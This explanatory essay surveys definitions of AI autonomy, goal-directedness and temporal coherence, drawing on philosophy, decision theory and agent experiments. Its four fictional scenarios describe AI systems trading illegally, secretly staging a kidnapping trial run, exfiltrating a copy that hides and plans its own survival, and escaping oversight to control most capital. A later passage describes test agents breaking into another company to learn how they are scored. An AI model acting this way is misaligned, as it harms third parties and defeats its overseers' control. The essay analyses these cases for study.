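On Hooker and Kim's account, where a goal comes from has little to do with autonomy. A robot that fetches medicine because its user asked could be acting autonomously if it had coherent reasons for doing so, while a system that chose its own goals and deceived its developers for convenience would not be acting autonomously. Hooker and Kim want to replace the common meaning of autonomy, so their definition is intentionally nearly the opposite of what people usually fear when they talk about autonomous machines. They don't claim that anyone can or should build machines that are autonomous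 in their sense.

Applying the account to a machine would also require knowing the machine's real reasons for acting. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance whose instructions allow sirens for non-emergency journeys, with a separate rule for each pair of places and each hour of the day. Each rule is so narrow that other drivers would hardly notice if everyone followed it. But the general policy behind the rules is to use sirens whenever they save time, which would lead drivers to ignore ambulances. An inspector would have to find that general policy, which is much harder when a neural network has learned it than when someone has written it down.

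### Authority instead of origin

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines an agent as autonomous if no one holds a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals come from. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The principal creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. Ferreira writes the mandate at time t as J_t. The agent is autonomous if J_t is empty and delegated otherwise.

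He separates three relations that people often confuse when they call a system "autonomous". Goal origin is where the goals came from. Ownership covers legal title, responsibility for the system, and the power to shut it down. Retained authority is the power to direct or override what the agent does under its mandate, and only this determines whether the agent is autonomous. An agent is therefore autonomous even if its owner can switch it off, as long as the owner has kept no authority over its goals.

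A self-driving car is delegated even if its owner sleeps all the way, because the owner sets the destination and can override the trip. But if one agent builds another, gives it a goal and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step, although it did not choose that goal. Ferreira also gives a game-playing agent that learns by playing against itself as an example of an autonomous agent. By his rule, it would be delegated if its developers had recorded its goals and kept the authority to change them.

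The thermostat no longer scores high under this definition. Its owner's chosen temperature is a minimal mandate, so the thermostat is under someone's authority however long it runs unattended. Ferreira calls it a delegated system rather than an agent, because an agent must also judge what matters in its situation and revise its behaviour based on results.

His definition is easier to apply than one based on where goals come from, because an inspector can find out who may give an agent orders and withdraw them by examining contracts, permissions and records, without having to settle which of the agent's goals are really its own. The drawback is that an agent's autonomy can change while the agent stays exactly the same. If a company dissolves and no one takes over the mandate, its purchasing agent becomes autonomous even though its weights, memory and list of orders to place are unchanged.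 This result is unacceptable to someone who wants "autonomy" to name an ability, as nostalgebraist did, but right for someone who needs to know whom to contact if the agent keeps placing orders. Ferreira, who works for a company called Wyrde AI, offers a theory and reports no experiments.

### The regress objection

Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations to stop a regress. An objector can start it again by asking where the motivations came from. The objection has four premises:

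1. Every goal of an AI system comes from an instruction, from its training or programming, or from another goal that it already has.
2. If it comes from another goal, that goal also has one of these sources.
3. No system has existed forever, so the chain ends, and it ends in training, programming or an instruction that the system did not choose.
4. A system sets its own goals only if the chain does not end in something that others gave it.

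It follows that no AI system sets its own goals.

The list of sources in the first premise is incomplete. A goal might also come from something an agent read while working, or from chance, since language models usually generate text with some randomness. This does little to weaken the objection, because the system did not choose those influences either, and the objector can add them to the list. The second and third premises are hard to deny.

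The usual reply to the fourth premise is to apply it to people. Nobody chooses their genes or their early upbringing. Hooker and Kim quote Wooldridge's remark that these, together with society, "have effectively conditioned us to restrict our possible choices". They also mention brain scans that detect activity a few seconds before a person decides to move a finger. If a goal with outside causes can never be one's own, then no human being has ever set a goal. Most people who deny autonomy to machines do so by contrasting them with humans, so they can't accept that conclusion.

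The objector can answer that engineers train a model to produce behaviour they want, whereas a child's genes and surroundings mostly were not designed to produce any particular result. Philosophers have a similar worry about manipulation. If a hypnotist gave someone both a desire and the higher-order desire to have it, the desire would pass Frankfurt's test for being the person's own. Mogensen therefore includes a condition about history. He says this might mean that if a value determines a person's behaviour and she cannot shed it, it must not have come from a process that bypassed her control over her own mind.

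When applied to AI, the condition gives a less sweeping result than the objection does. A model has no control over its mind before its first training, so that training has nothing to bypass. Much the same is true of a baby. Retraining a working system to install a value looks more like hypnosis. In both cases, it matters whether the system can afterwards examine the value and give it up. This is Yamada's condition of being able to revise one's standards, and researchers could test for it.

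*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* proposes another solution, in which an agent may start with goals that others gave it and develop new ones as it pursues them. Each agent follows its own path, so its type and original goals are not enough to predict its new goals. The stronger part of the proposal is that the new goals result from how that particular agent pursued the old ones. Unpredictability alone would not make the goals its own, since a roulette wheel is also unpredictable.

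Hooker and Kim reply that an action can have physical causes from before the agent existed and still be autonomous, because the agent's reasons also explain it. They admit that this may not fully resolve the problem of free will.

The regress objection is right that even a self-set goal has outside causes, but requiring a goal to have none would rule out humans as well. Definitions based on goal origin need a narrower standard that specifies which outside causes count against a system. Ferreira's definition doesn't need one, because it allows autonomous agents to have goals of any origin.

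### Four scenarios

The Effective Altruism Forum post criticizing confused terminology presents four fictional stories, all set in 2028. They show cases where the origin of an AI system's goals does not correspond to the system's authority.

In the first, a financial firm gives a language model money and instructs it to trade. Some of the most profitable strategies the model finds would normally be illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers, and the firm's reviewers don't look closely. The model has weak autonomy because it finds the means to a goal the firm set. Ferreira would call it delegated, since the firm can withdraw the model's authority to trade at any time.

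In the second, a criminal group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. The group asks a system for a plan and tells it to present the plan before acting. The system plans to kidnap an official, decides it needs a trial run, arranges one without telling the group, and leaves a stranger locked in a room. Nobody asked for a kidnapping or a trial run, so the system forms those goals itself, but only as steps towards the goal it already has. It is still a delegated agent, and it exceeds its mandate by acting before the group has seen the plan.

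In the third story, a laboratory team testing whether a new model can be misused asks it to build an "autonomous version of itself". The model gets a copy out of the laboratory, but the team records the attempt as a failure. The copy works out what an autonomous AI would do, concludes that it must be hostile, and starts to hide, gather resources and plan for its own survival. All these goals come from its interpretation of one instruction. It is unclear whether anyone holds a mandate over the copy, because the team gave the instruction but doesn't know there is anything to revoke.

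In the fourth, the builders instruct a system to be self-aware and to choose its own goals. It chooses harmless-looking ones at first, such as making money and making its parts more reliable, and it checks in with its builders. After three months it hardly asks them anything, and they no longer know how to send it instructions. Eventually it controls almost all the capital on earth, and nobody knows what its goals are.

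According to the post, this system follows its instructions "exactly and narrowly", and yet it qualifies as self-directed if any system could. These claims are compatible because the builders told the system to choose its own goals but left the choice of goals to it. Similarly, if a mother tells her son to pick his own degree and he picks physics, the choice of physics is his. On Yamada's definition, the system therefore has strong autonomy over its particular goals. It has strong autonomy over everything only if it could also give up the instruction to choose, since otherwise one of its standards would still be somebody else's.

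A supporter of the regress objection would still trace all the system's goals to the builders' instruction and its training. This causal history is correct, but it would be of very little use to the builders, who could not have predicted from their instruction what the system would do.

Under Ferreira's definition, the system's classification can change over time. At first the builders can direct the system and it reports to them, so it is delegated even though it chooses its own goals. If they later hand over all authority, it becomes autonomous. In the story, however, they lose the means of using their authority without handing it over. Ferreira requires an "operative" mandate, which could mean one that is formally in force or one that the principal can actually exercise. On the first reading, a system that nobody can instruct is still under its builders' authority, which could mislead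 anyone who relies on the definition for safety.

The post concludes that a system does not need goals of its own to be dangerous. In all four stories, people gave an instruction, and the harm came from vague instructions, malice or carelessness.

### Agents without an assigned task

A small experiment resembles the beginning of the fourth story. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models with no assigned task: Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Grok 4 from xAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for a total of 18 runs. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote itself a note, which the scaffold passed to the next cycle. The agent could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. It could not act on anything else.

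Each agent's system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking. In the remaining seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

One o3 agent started by reading about ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with a scent, and some algorithms copy this method. By the third cycle, the agent was working on an algorithm with a second scent that marks bad routes. It then did some of the mathematics and wrote a program. It couldn't run code, so it checked the program by working through it in its notes, and found four mistakes. A Gemini agent tried to predict its own first action in its next cycle and got it wrong.

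All six runs of the two OpenAI models produced projects, and all three runs of Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 did something different each time. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue after the session ended.

The results show that a language model agent can form a specific goal that no one gave it and pursue it for several cycles. Neither the prompt nor the operator mentioned a scent for bad routes. In that limited sense, the agent formulated its own goal, which an agent with purely executive autonomy does not do.

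The experiment also supports the objector's claim about training. All the agents received the same instructions, so the differences between models probably come mainly from how their developers trained them. Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation of the behaviour. However, each model had only three runs, and Szeider kept the randomness of the outputs low, which tends to make repeated runs alike. Low randomness can't fully explain the consistency, since Grok 4 had the lowest setting and varied the most.

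The agents also had some direction. The same prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, and the agents did explore. In some runs, the operator's replies shaped the work too. When Opus 4.1 asked about the purpose of their exchange, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent made finitude its main theme. The experiment does not establish strong autonomy, because Szeider did not test whether an agent would refuse to explore or could revise its standards for what makes a topic interesting. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

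### Exceeding authority on an assigned task

Agents can exceed their limits without having any goal of their own. For example, agents that a developer is testing for cybersecurity skills might break into another company's computers to find out how the test's scoring program works.

The agents have a task, and anyone who wants to do well on a test has a reason to learn how it is scored. The break-in therefore serves a subgoal of the assigned task, like the trial run in the kidnapping story. This is weak autonomy, although the agents chose a very bad means. The break-in can be explained without assuming that they have an ultimate goal nobody gave them.

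In Ferreira's account, these agents are delegated but violate their authority. An agent may act only with the permission of every party with a binding claim, including the principal and outside authorities, so an instruction to do well on a test does not authorise a break-in at another company. Ferreira defines agency loss as the value of the best action the agent was allowed to take minus the value of the action it took, both judged by the mandate's standards. He applies this measure only to actions within the agent's authority and scores violations separately. Otherwise, an agent that broke into a company and got a better result on its task than any permitted action would have produced would have a negative loss.

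## Temporally coherent consequentialism in pursuit of persistent goals

The reader who suggested this phrase as a replacement for "autonomy" did not define its terms, but each has a meaning in earlier work. "Consequentialism" describes how a system chooses its actions, "temporally coherent" describes how its choices at different times fit together, and "persistent goals" are what it acts to achieve. The phrase sets no condition on human supervision or on who chose the goals, so an agent that waits for approval before every step, or works on a goal its user assigned, could satisfy it.

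### Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

Consequentialism here means a kind of thinking, rather than the theory of right and wrong from moral philosophy. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a system as reasoning this way if it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. The system has to forecast the results of its available actions, rank those results, and take the action whose forecast result ranks highest.

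Forecasts are usually uncertain, so the agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. The standard rule, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states in words, is to choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent values it. The sum runs over all outcomes. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives an example with fruit. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade your apple for a fair coin flip that gives you an orange for heads or three plums for tails. The offer's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple's 1, so accepting is the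 better choice.

A chess program that searches through its own moves and the opponent's replies is a consequentialist, but it forecasts only what happens on the board. A human player can see that winning the game may win the tournament, that the prize money could rent a car, and that the car could go to the supermarket for milk. Arbital calls this cross-domain consequentialism. The 2022 list implies a similar ability, because an agent that stops playing a video game when its larger goals require it must connect events inside the game with events outside.

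Some systems behave as if they had predicted an outcome when they have not. Spiders spin webs that catch flies, but natural selection produced this behavior without predicting its result. A program that learned the video game Pong by trial and error may just repeat paddle movements that won before. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. The difference becomes visible when the environment changes. When humans started using birth control, for example, their genes did not change in response. One can therefore test a system for consequentialism by making its usual action stop working and seeing whether it finds another. A system with enough habits could pass many such tests without planning, so a pass is evidence of planning but not proof.

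### Preferences about future states and other preferences

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) uses "consequentialism" only for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, and ideally long after. An agent can also have other preferences, which can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action.

Byrnes asked whether a powerful AI could be corrigible, meaning that it would let people shut it off or change its goals. He suspected that an agent with preferences only about future states could not be. He sketched an AI that makes paperclips and scores every plan on whether it ends with many paperclips and on whether humans remain in control, then combines the two scores. The control score can't be a ranking of final states, because a plan that took control away from people now and gave it back decades later could end in the same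 state as a plan that never took it away.

The sketch is far from a design. Byrnes left open how the AI would learn the concept of control well enough to apply it in strange situations, and one commenter told him to write the proposal in mathematics for a toy environment. But the sketch shows that an agent can plan by outcomes and also care about other things, as people do, and Byrnes concluded that consequentialism is "not all-or-nothing".

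The phrase is better read as referring to mixed consequentialism, in which an agent cares about outcomes but also about other things. Requiring pure consequentialism would exclude most people, who keep promises and refuse to cheat even when doing otherwise would lead to a slightly better outcome. Nothing on the 2022 list requires an agent to care only about outcomes.

### The 2014 definition of an autonomous agent

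*Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design* (2014), a forum post published eight years before nostalgebraist's, used "autonomous" for something close to consequentialism. It counts an agent as autonomous if it has sensors and actuators, an internal representation of its goals, and a planning function that chooses actions to maximise the desirability of the expected outcomes. A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a stored target temperature but does not plan, so it is not autonomous in this sense. The definition has no condition about time, so an agent whose goals changed every minute could satisfy it.

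The post uses "desires" to mean the goals that an agent represents internally. It distinguishes these from the agent's empirical goals, which an observer might infer by watching it for a long time, and from its reflective goals, which the agent would settle on if it revised its goals. The payroll script has an empirical goal of paying the staff but no desires. An agent might keep the same written goal for years while its behaviour drifted towards something else, so anyone who calls a goal persistent has to say which kind of goal they mean.

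The post then argues against building only agents of this kind. It was inspired by the Buddhist question of whether, if an enlightened being has no desires, somebody could program an AI that works for the enlightenment of all beings without desiring it. Although some utility function describes any agent's behaviour, the post argues that this function need not be the agent's desire, because it might be too complex for the agent to represent. An observer could still use it to describe the agent.

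That reply is correct but limited. The alternative design is much vaguer. The agent would perceive other people's desires, adopt them for a while, and reconcile them through "the logic of the entire system" of agent and environment, but the post doesn't explain how the agent would choose what to do next. One commenter thought the agent would simply be maximising human values, which is what many designers of safe AI already wanted.

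### A preference that reverses

"Temporal coherence" can mean that an agent's preferences keep the same order over time. It can also mean that an agent keeps its goals when its context changes, as when the agent on the 2022 list moves to an unfamiliar room. Lassiter and Bent use the term to mean consistency across memory, context and intent.

An agent can have one of these without the others. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, the reader who thought goals were separable from coherence gave the example of GPT-3 writing a novel. If the model could remember earlier chapters, or if its training continued as it wrote, it might keep its plot consistent without becoming any more of an agent. It would be consistent across memory and context but have no goal that had to persist.

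To illustrate preference reversal, suppose an agent can choose a reward of 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13, and it values a reward of A that is D days away at A/(1+D). A second agent multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay.

| Day of judgement | A/(1+D): 50 on day 10 | A/(1+D): 100 on day 13 | Factor 0.9: 50 on day 10 | Factor 0.9: 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
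| 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 72.9 |

Under A/(1+D), the agent at first prefers the 100, is indifferent on day 8 and prefers the 50 by day 10, although it has learned nothing new. The other agent's preference never changes, because the extra three days multiply the later reward by 0.9³, or 0.729, whether the rewards are near or far away.

Impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.7 would choose the 50, because 100 × 0.7³ is 34.3, but it would have made the same choice on day 0. An agent can also switch coherently if it learns that the day-13 payment will probably fail.

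The reversal can cost the agent money. If it holds a voucher for the 50, it will pay a cent on day 0 to exchange it for the 100. On day 10 it will pay another cent to change back, leaving it with its original voucher and two cents less. On both days it chose the action with the better predicted outcome. Consequentialism therefore doesn't guarantee temporal coherence, and the phrase needs both terms.

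### The argument from coherence to goals

Yudkowsky uses losses of this kind to argue that a sensible agent must maximise expected utility. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a cent to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then swap that for onion, and the onion for mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one cent less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the original slice is strictly better. No set of utilities can describe the person's preferences, since each topping would need a higher utility than itself.

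His version of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choices under risk, involves time as well. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that gives the player a 50% chance of getting nothing. A person with both preferences will pay a cent before the flip to choose the $5 million gamble and, if still in the game after the flip, another cent to switch back to the certain $1 million.

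Similar arguments apply to beliefs. A bookmaker might price $1 tickets on event A at 60 cents, on event B given A at 70 cents (with a refund if A doesn't happen), and on both together at 20 cents. The last price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A customer who sells the bookmaker ten tickets of each of the first two kinds and buys ten of the last makes $4 if A doesn't happen and $1 if it does, whether or not B happens.

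Yudkowsky concludes that we can view an agent as maximising expected utility if it doesn't give up things it wants in exchange for nothing. He says that his demonstrations are not proofs and refers readers to formal results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem establishes the general claim.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* applies the idea to AI. Training that is strong and general enough to remove obviously wasteful behaviour should also remove any incoherence that humans could easily predict, so a very capable system would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. It then seems to follow almost directly that the system would be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains this as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes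 more likely.

### Shah's objection and the replies

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to that last step. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the universe in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for any behaviour, so we can't infer whether a system has goals from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

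The same trick makes the pizza customer's choices coherent. Byrnes imagines that the customer doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. Each cent then buys a little entertainment, so no money is wasted. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the customer cares about which slice they end up with.

One reply is to allow only utilities of that kind. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* does this with a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number earns points. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5 (otherwise it stays the same), or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. From 23, these operations lead to 25, 22, 23 and 70. The value of holding 23 after five turns must therefore equal the highest value among holding 25, 22, 23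 or 70 after six.

This constraint, a Bellman equation, holds however many points each final number earns. If a system's values violate it, the system is not maximising any utility function over final numbers. But if the player could also earn points on every turn, those points could be chosen to fit any set of values, and the constraint would rule nothing out. Coherence therefore places a definite restriction on agents that plan for the distant future, but very little restriction on agents in general.

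In a comment on the same post, Byrnes objected to treating long-range planners and rocks as the only two possibilities. He gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and to act honourably at all times. Bob might turn down the fastest way out of debt without making any mistake by his own standards, so it would be wrong to judge him by the constraint.

Ronny Fernandez also replies to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that anything maximises some utility function, but argues that if it is useful to model a thing as maximising one, the thing will seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. The twitching robot's utility function is no help in predicting its behaviour, because one would already have to know every twitch to write the function down. By contrast, assuming that a strong chess player wants to win does help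 to predict the player's moves.

Grace accepts the logical point too, but thinks that coherence still pushes real agents towards goals. Her summary for AI Impacts describes a creature that will sometimes trade up to fifteen blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to trade more than ten. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a rate of around twelve. It is very unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to perform one exact sequence of purchases. It will want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Inconsistency also makes a company get less done if it replaces its chief executive every few months and each new one has different plans.

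The pressure has an effect only if the agent notices the inconsistency, loses enough by it to care, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can change its own preferences. Its developers could also do this for it. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure exists but may often be too weak to matter.

Shah seems to be right about the logic and Grace about the likely direction of change, though nobody has shown how strong the pressure for that change is. "Coherent" therefore excludes almost nothing until someone specifies what the agent's preferences are about. The words "in pursuit of persistent goals" specify this, so they are not redundant.

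### Keeping to a plan

On day 10, the agent that values rewards at A/(1+D) must either wait for the 100, against its present judgement, or take the 50 and abandon its earlier decision. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses a person with a similar problem. She resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, but knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that afterwards she will regret doing so.

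In Bratman's account, people govern themselves at a given moment if their standpoint guides what they do. Their standpoint consists of their values, plans and policies, when these are coherent enough to settle where they stand. People govern themselves over time only if they govern themselves at each stage. Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast before the sirens sing, successfully manages his future behaviour, but he isn't governing himself while he struggles against the ropes.

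The stages must also connect as the stages of a plan do. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French, and who sees no common measure for the two. If he decides to stay, then reconsiders and leaves, each decision agrees with something he values, so he governs himself both times. But he has dropped his plan without gaining a better reason, which makes him less self-governing over time. A test for preference reversal would not detect this, because he never ranked one option above the other.

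Changing a plan isn't always a failure. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law for good reasons keeps her overall plan to earn a degree, and refusing to switch would be stubborn.

Bratman argues that these connections matter by comparing them with the way people act together. People with a shared project intend to complete it partly through one another's intentions, and they fit their detailed plans together. Similarly, someone who decides in the afternoon how to answer questions at an evening interview leaves the details until the evening, then fills them in to suit the earlier decision. The influence runs only forwards in time, but this is also true of some shared projects, such as a cathedral built over generations.

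To explain willpower, Bratman proposes that people can value governing themselves over time as an end in itself. At the party, this end gives extra weight to the woman's morning resolution. If that weight is great enough, her standpoint at that moment favours stopping at one drink after all. Bratman rejects the simpler idea that she only values steadiness, because that would be a concern for mental tidiness and hardly worth having.

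In the example of the two rewards, the agent on day 10 values the 100 at only 25 and the immediate reward at 50. Under the proposal, it can also value keeping to its plan. If that is worth 30 to it, waiting is worth 55 in total and the agent waits. If it is worth 20, waiting is worth 45 and the agent takes the immediate reward. An agent can therefore act coherently over time even though its valuation of the rewards reverses. However, it must know on day 10 what it planned on day 0, and in a language model agent that depends on the scaffold.

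### Goals that depend on the situation

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two writers on AI safety, distinguishes an agent that has the same goal in every context from one that can pursue goals capably but whose goal, if it has one, depends on the context. One participant, Matt, thinks a very capable AI need only be the second kind of agent. The other thinks such an AI would not stay that way once it reflected on its goals.

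Matt's example is a system that carries out a six-month research project in machine learning. It has to identify an objective, break it into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. He thinks it could do all this with the computers it has been given and never consider breaking into a server to get more, even if it knew how. This would be because it had learned how to work from human examples that didn't include breaking into servers, not because a rule stopped it. The same system might choose chess moves by searching ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it had heard. Matt therefore treats how much a system knows as separate from how widely it reasons about consequences.

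Matt's opponent answers that research constantly requires people to notice what they lack and get it, so a system that had learned to do this in thousands of different situations would probably do it with computing power too. He claims that any really new six-month project contains more than ten steps that are less like the training data than getting extra processors would be. Matt has no refutation, but both admit they have no good way to measure how similar a step is to the training data. They disagree about what training produces, so experiments are more likely to settle the question than further argument.

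Matt deliberately groups two properties under one heading. An agent may pursue its goal in every context but only by certain means, or it may drop the goal when it leaves a particular context. Only the second property conflicts with the 2022 list. For example, a research system that works on the same project in every context but never breaks into a server still has a persistent goal.

### The temporal gap

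An agent can remember all its commitments and still fail to act on them together. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant to stay within a budget and book only hotels with step-free access. If the user asks about either instruction, the assistant looks up the right note and answers correctly. But when it books a hotel, the scaffold loads only the budget note, and the assistant chooses a cheap hotel without step-free access.

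Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, analyse this failure, which they call the temporal gap. They divide an agent's operation into small steps, such as one call to the model or one memory lookup, and examine several consecutive steps as a window. A commitment is active at a step if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. Every commitment might be active somewhere in the window, or there might be a single step at which all of them are active together. If ◇ means "at some step in the window", then for commitments p and q:

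◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but ◇p ∧ ◇q does not imply ◇(p ∧ q).

The proof is a simple example in which p is active only at even-numbered steps and q only at odd-numbered ones. Any window of at least two steps contains both, so a tester who asks about them separately will always get the right answers. But they are never active at the same step, so the agent will fail any task that requires it to apply them together.

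Perrier and Bennett propose two scores. Weak persistence is the share of windows in which every commitment is active at some step, and strong persistence is the share in which all are active at the same step. The agent in the proof scores 100% on weak persistence and 0% on strong persistence. Even strong persistence is slightly too easy to satisfy if the window is long, because the agent may act at a different step from the one at which all commitments are active. A better test of whether the travel assistant is safe to use would be to check which commitments are active at the booking step.

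Perrier and Bennett show that the gap is possible, but they measured no real agents, so how often it occurs is unknown. A scaffold that puts every commitment into the context window at every step would close the gap, but it would use space that a long task may need for other things, and the model might still ignore some of the context. Their analysis covers what the scaffold supplies, so it doesn't address habits that training has built into the weights.

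The same gap could explain why a system that knows the war is over still plans shipments around the old front line. Likewise, a goal that exists only in a stored file doesn't help until something loads it.

### A frozen AlphaZero

AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and replies and chooses moves by their expected results, so it is a consequentialist within the game. It also has no preference reversals of the kind in the table, provided that a win counts the same on move 10 as on move 40. Its weights are frozen, so nothing that happens in one game changes how it plays the next.

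Suppose AlphaZero counts a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and comes to the last game of a match in which it needs only a draw. It can choose a safe line that certainly draws or a risky one that wins 60% of the time and loses 40% of the time. The risky line has an expected value of 0.2 and the safe line has a value of 0, so AlphaZero takes the risky line and accepts a 40% chance of losing the match. A human player would take the draw. AlphaZero represents the game but not the match, and it has no larger goal that a draw could serve.

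The phrase fits the 2022 list only if "persistent" means that a goal continues to guide the system's choices when the task, the context or the session changes. If it meant only that a goal never changes, AlphaZero would satisfy the whole phrase, since it always plays to win, despite having almost none of the eight abilities. AlphaZero aims to win each new game because its designers built that aim in, but no aim connects one game with another or continues after play ends.

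### Coverage of the 2022 list

Even on the strict reading, the phrase covers only part of nostalgebraist's list.

| Ability on the 2022 list | Does the phrase require it? |
|---|---|
| Operating over long intervals | Partly, since the goals have to last |
| Remembering specific experiences | No |
| Keeping and forgetting things in a way that serves its goals | No |
| Re-evaluating old events in the light of new evidence | Only if coherence includes beliefs |
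| Continually adjusting its picture of the world | Only if coherence includes beliefs |
| Changing itself without losing knowledge or skill | No, only the goals have to survive |
| Awareness of the wider context | Yes |
| Stable high-level goals | Yes |

An agent can fit the phrase without having memory or the ability to learn. Long-term goals give it good reasons to want both, but it may still lack them. For example, a delivery robot could have the same goal every day and plan its route by predicted arrival times, but start each morning with the same map. If it finds a bridge closed on Monday, it will take another road that day, then drive to the bridge again on Tuesday.

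The robot is a consequentialist with a persistent goal, and its preferences never reverse. But if temporal coherence also covers beliefs, the robot lacks it, because on Monday evening it believed the bridge was closed and on Tuesday morning, without any new evidence, it believed the bridge was open. Letting it save changes to the map could fix this. The robot would then meet every condition in the phrase, but it might still take as long to plan its thousandth detour as its first, and it would have no way to decide which of its thousands of saved changes to discard.

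## Long-term goal pursuit with online learning of meta-strategies

The reader who proposed "temporally coherent consequentialism" also suggested "long-term goal pursuit across varying tasks with online-learning of meta-strategies". The second phrase requires a system to improve at skills such as planning. A delivery robot that saves changes to its map will remember a closed bridge, but it may never get better at planning detours.

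A long-term goal takes many tasks to achieve and has to persist between them, as in the first phrase. The tasks count as varied if no single method suits them all. A robot that sweeps the same floor every day can use one method, so it doesn't need to learn how to choose between methods. Online learning includes only what a system learns after its developers put it to use, so GPT-3 fails this condition regardless of how many writing styles it learned in training.

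"Meta-strategy" is the hardest term to interpret. The reader neither defined it nor gave an example in the comments on *Autonomy the missing AGI ingredient*. The word suggests a way of choosing or revising strategies across tasks, where a strategy is a way of doing one kind of task, such as fixing a bug by reading the code.

### A rule that experience changes

Let x be a task, m the contents of the system's memory, and M a rule that selects a strategy s:

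s = M(x, m)

When the task is over, the system observes a result r, and three things can change. The memory can gain a record. The strategy can improve, so that the system does the same kind of task better next time. Or the rule itself can change:

M(new) = U(M(old), x, s, r)

U is whatever procedure revises the rule. On this reading, a system learns a meta-strategy online if U runs while the system is in use and tends to improve the system's choices.

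This definition is difficult to apply because we have to decide what counts as memory and what counts as the rule. Suppose the system keeps the settings of M in a file. If we count the file as part of the memory, then without changing the system we can describe it as following one fixed rule forever, namely "read the file and do what it says".

A practical solution is to count facts, records of past tasks and the strategies themselves as memory, and anything that determines which strategy suits which task as part of M. A tester can then restore the original M, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the system chooses worse strategies.

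### An invented example with a coding agent

Suppose a company has an agent that maintains its booking software, with the long-term goal of keeping failures rare. The agent has two strategies for fixing a bug. It can look for the fault by reading the code, starting with the file named in the error message, which takes 20 minutes if the fault is in that file and 180 minutes if it is elsewhere. Or it can write a small test that reproduces the failure and use it to find the fault, which takes 60 minutes in either case.

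On its first task, the agent discovers that the company's tests crash unless it starts the database first. It saves a note, and on the second task it starts the database straight away. The agent has remembered a fact, but neither strategy has changed.

On the third task, the agent reproduces a bug with a test that passes in the morning and fails in the afternoon, because the test reads the real time. From then on, the agent sets the clock to a fixed time in every test it writes. This improves its strategy for reproducing bugs but doesn't help it decide when to reproduce one.

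That decision depends on the probability p that the fault is in the named file. Reading takes an average of 20p + 180(1 − p) minutes, or 180 − 160p, which is less than 60 only if p is above 0.75. The agent initially assumes that p is 0.9 for every bug, so it expects reading to take 36 minutes and always reads first.

Over the next twenty tasks, the assumption is about right for bugs that involve a single program. But in eight of the tasks the data came from another program, and the fault was in the named file in only two of those. If p is 0.25 for such bugs, reading takes 140 minutes on average. This time M has changed, because the agent now reads first when a bug involves one program and reproduces the bug first when it involves several.

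Later the company buys a ticketing system written in another programming language. The note about the database is useless there, but the new rule applies immediately to bugs that involve both systems. The rule could also be wrong, for instance if the ticketing system's error messages trace bad data to its source. An agent that kept counting would notice this and revise the rule again.

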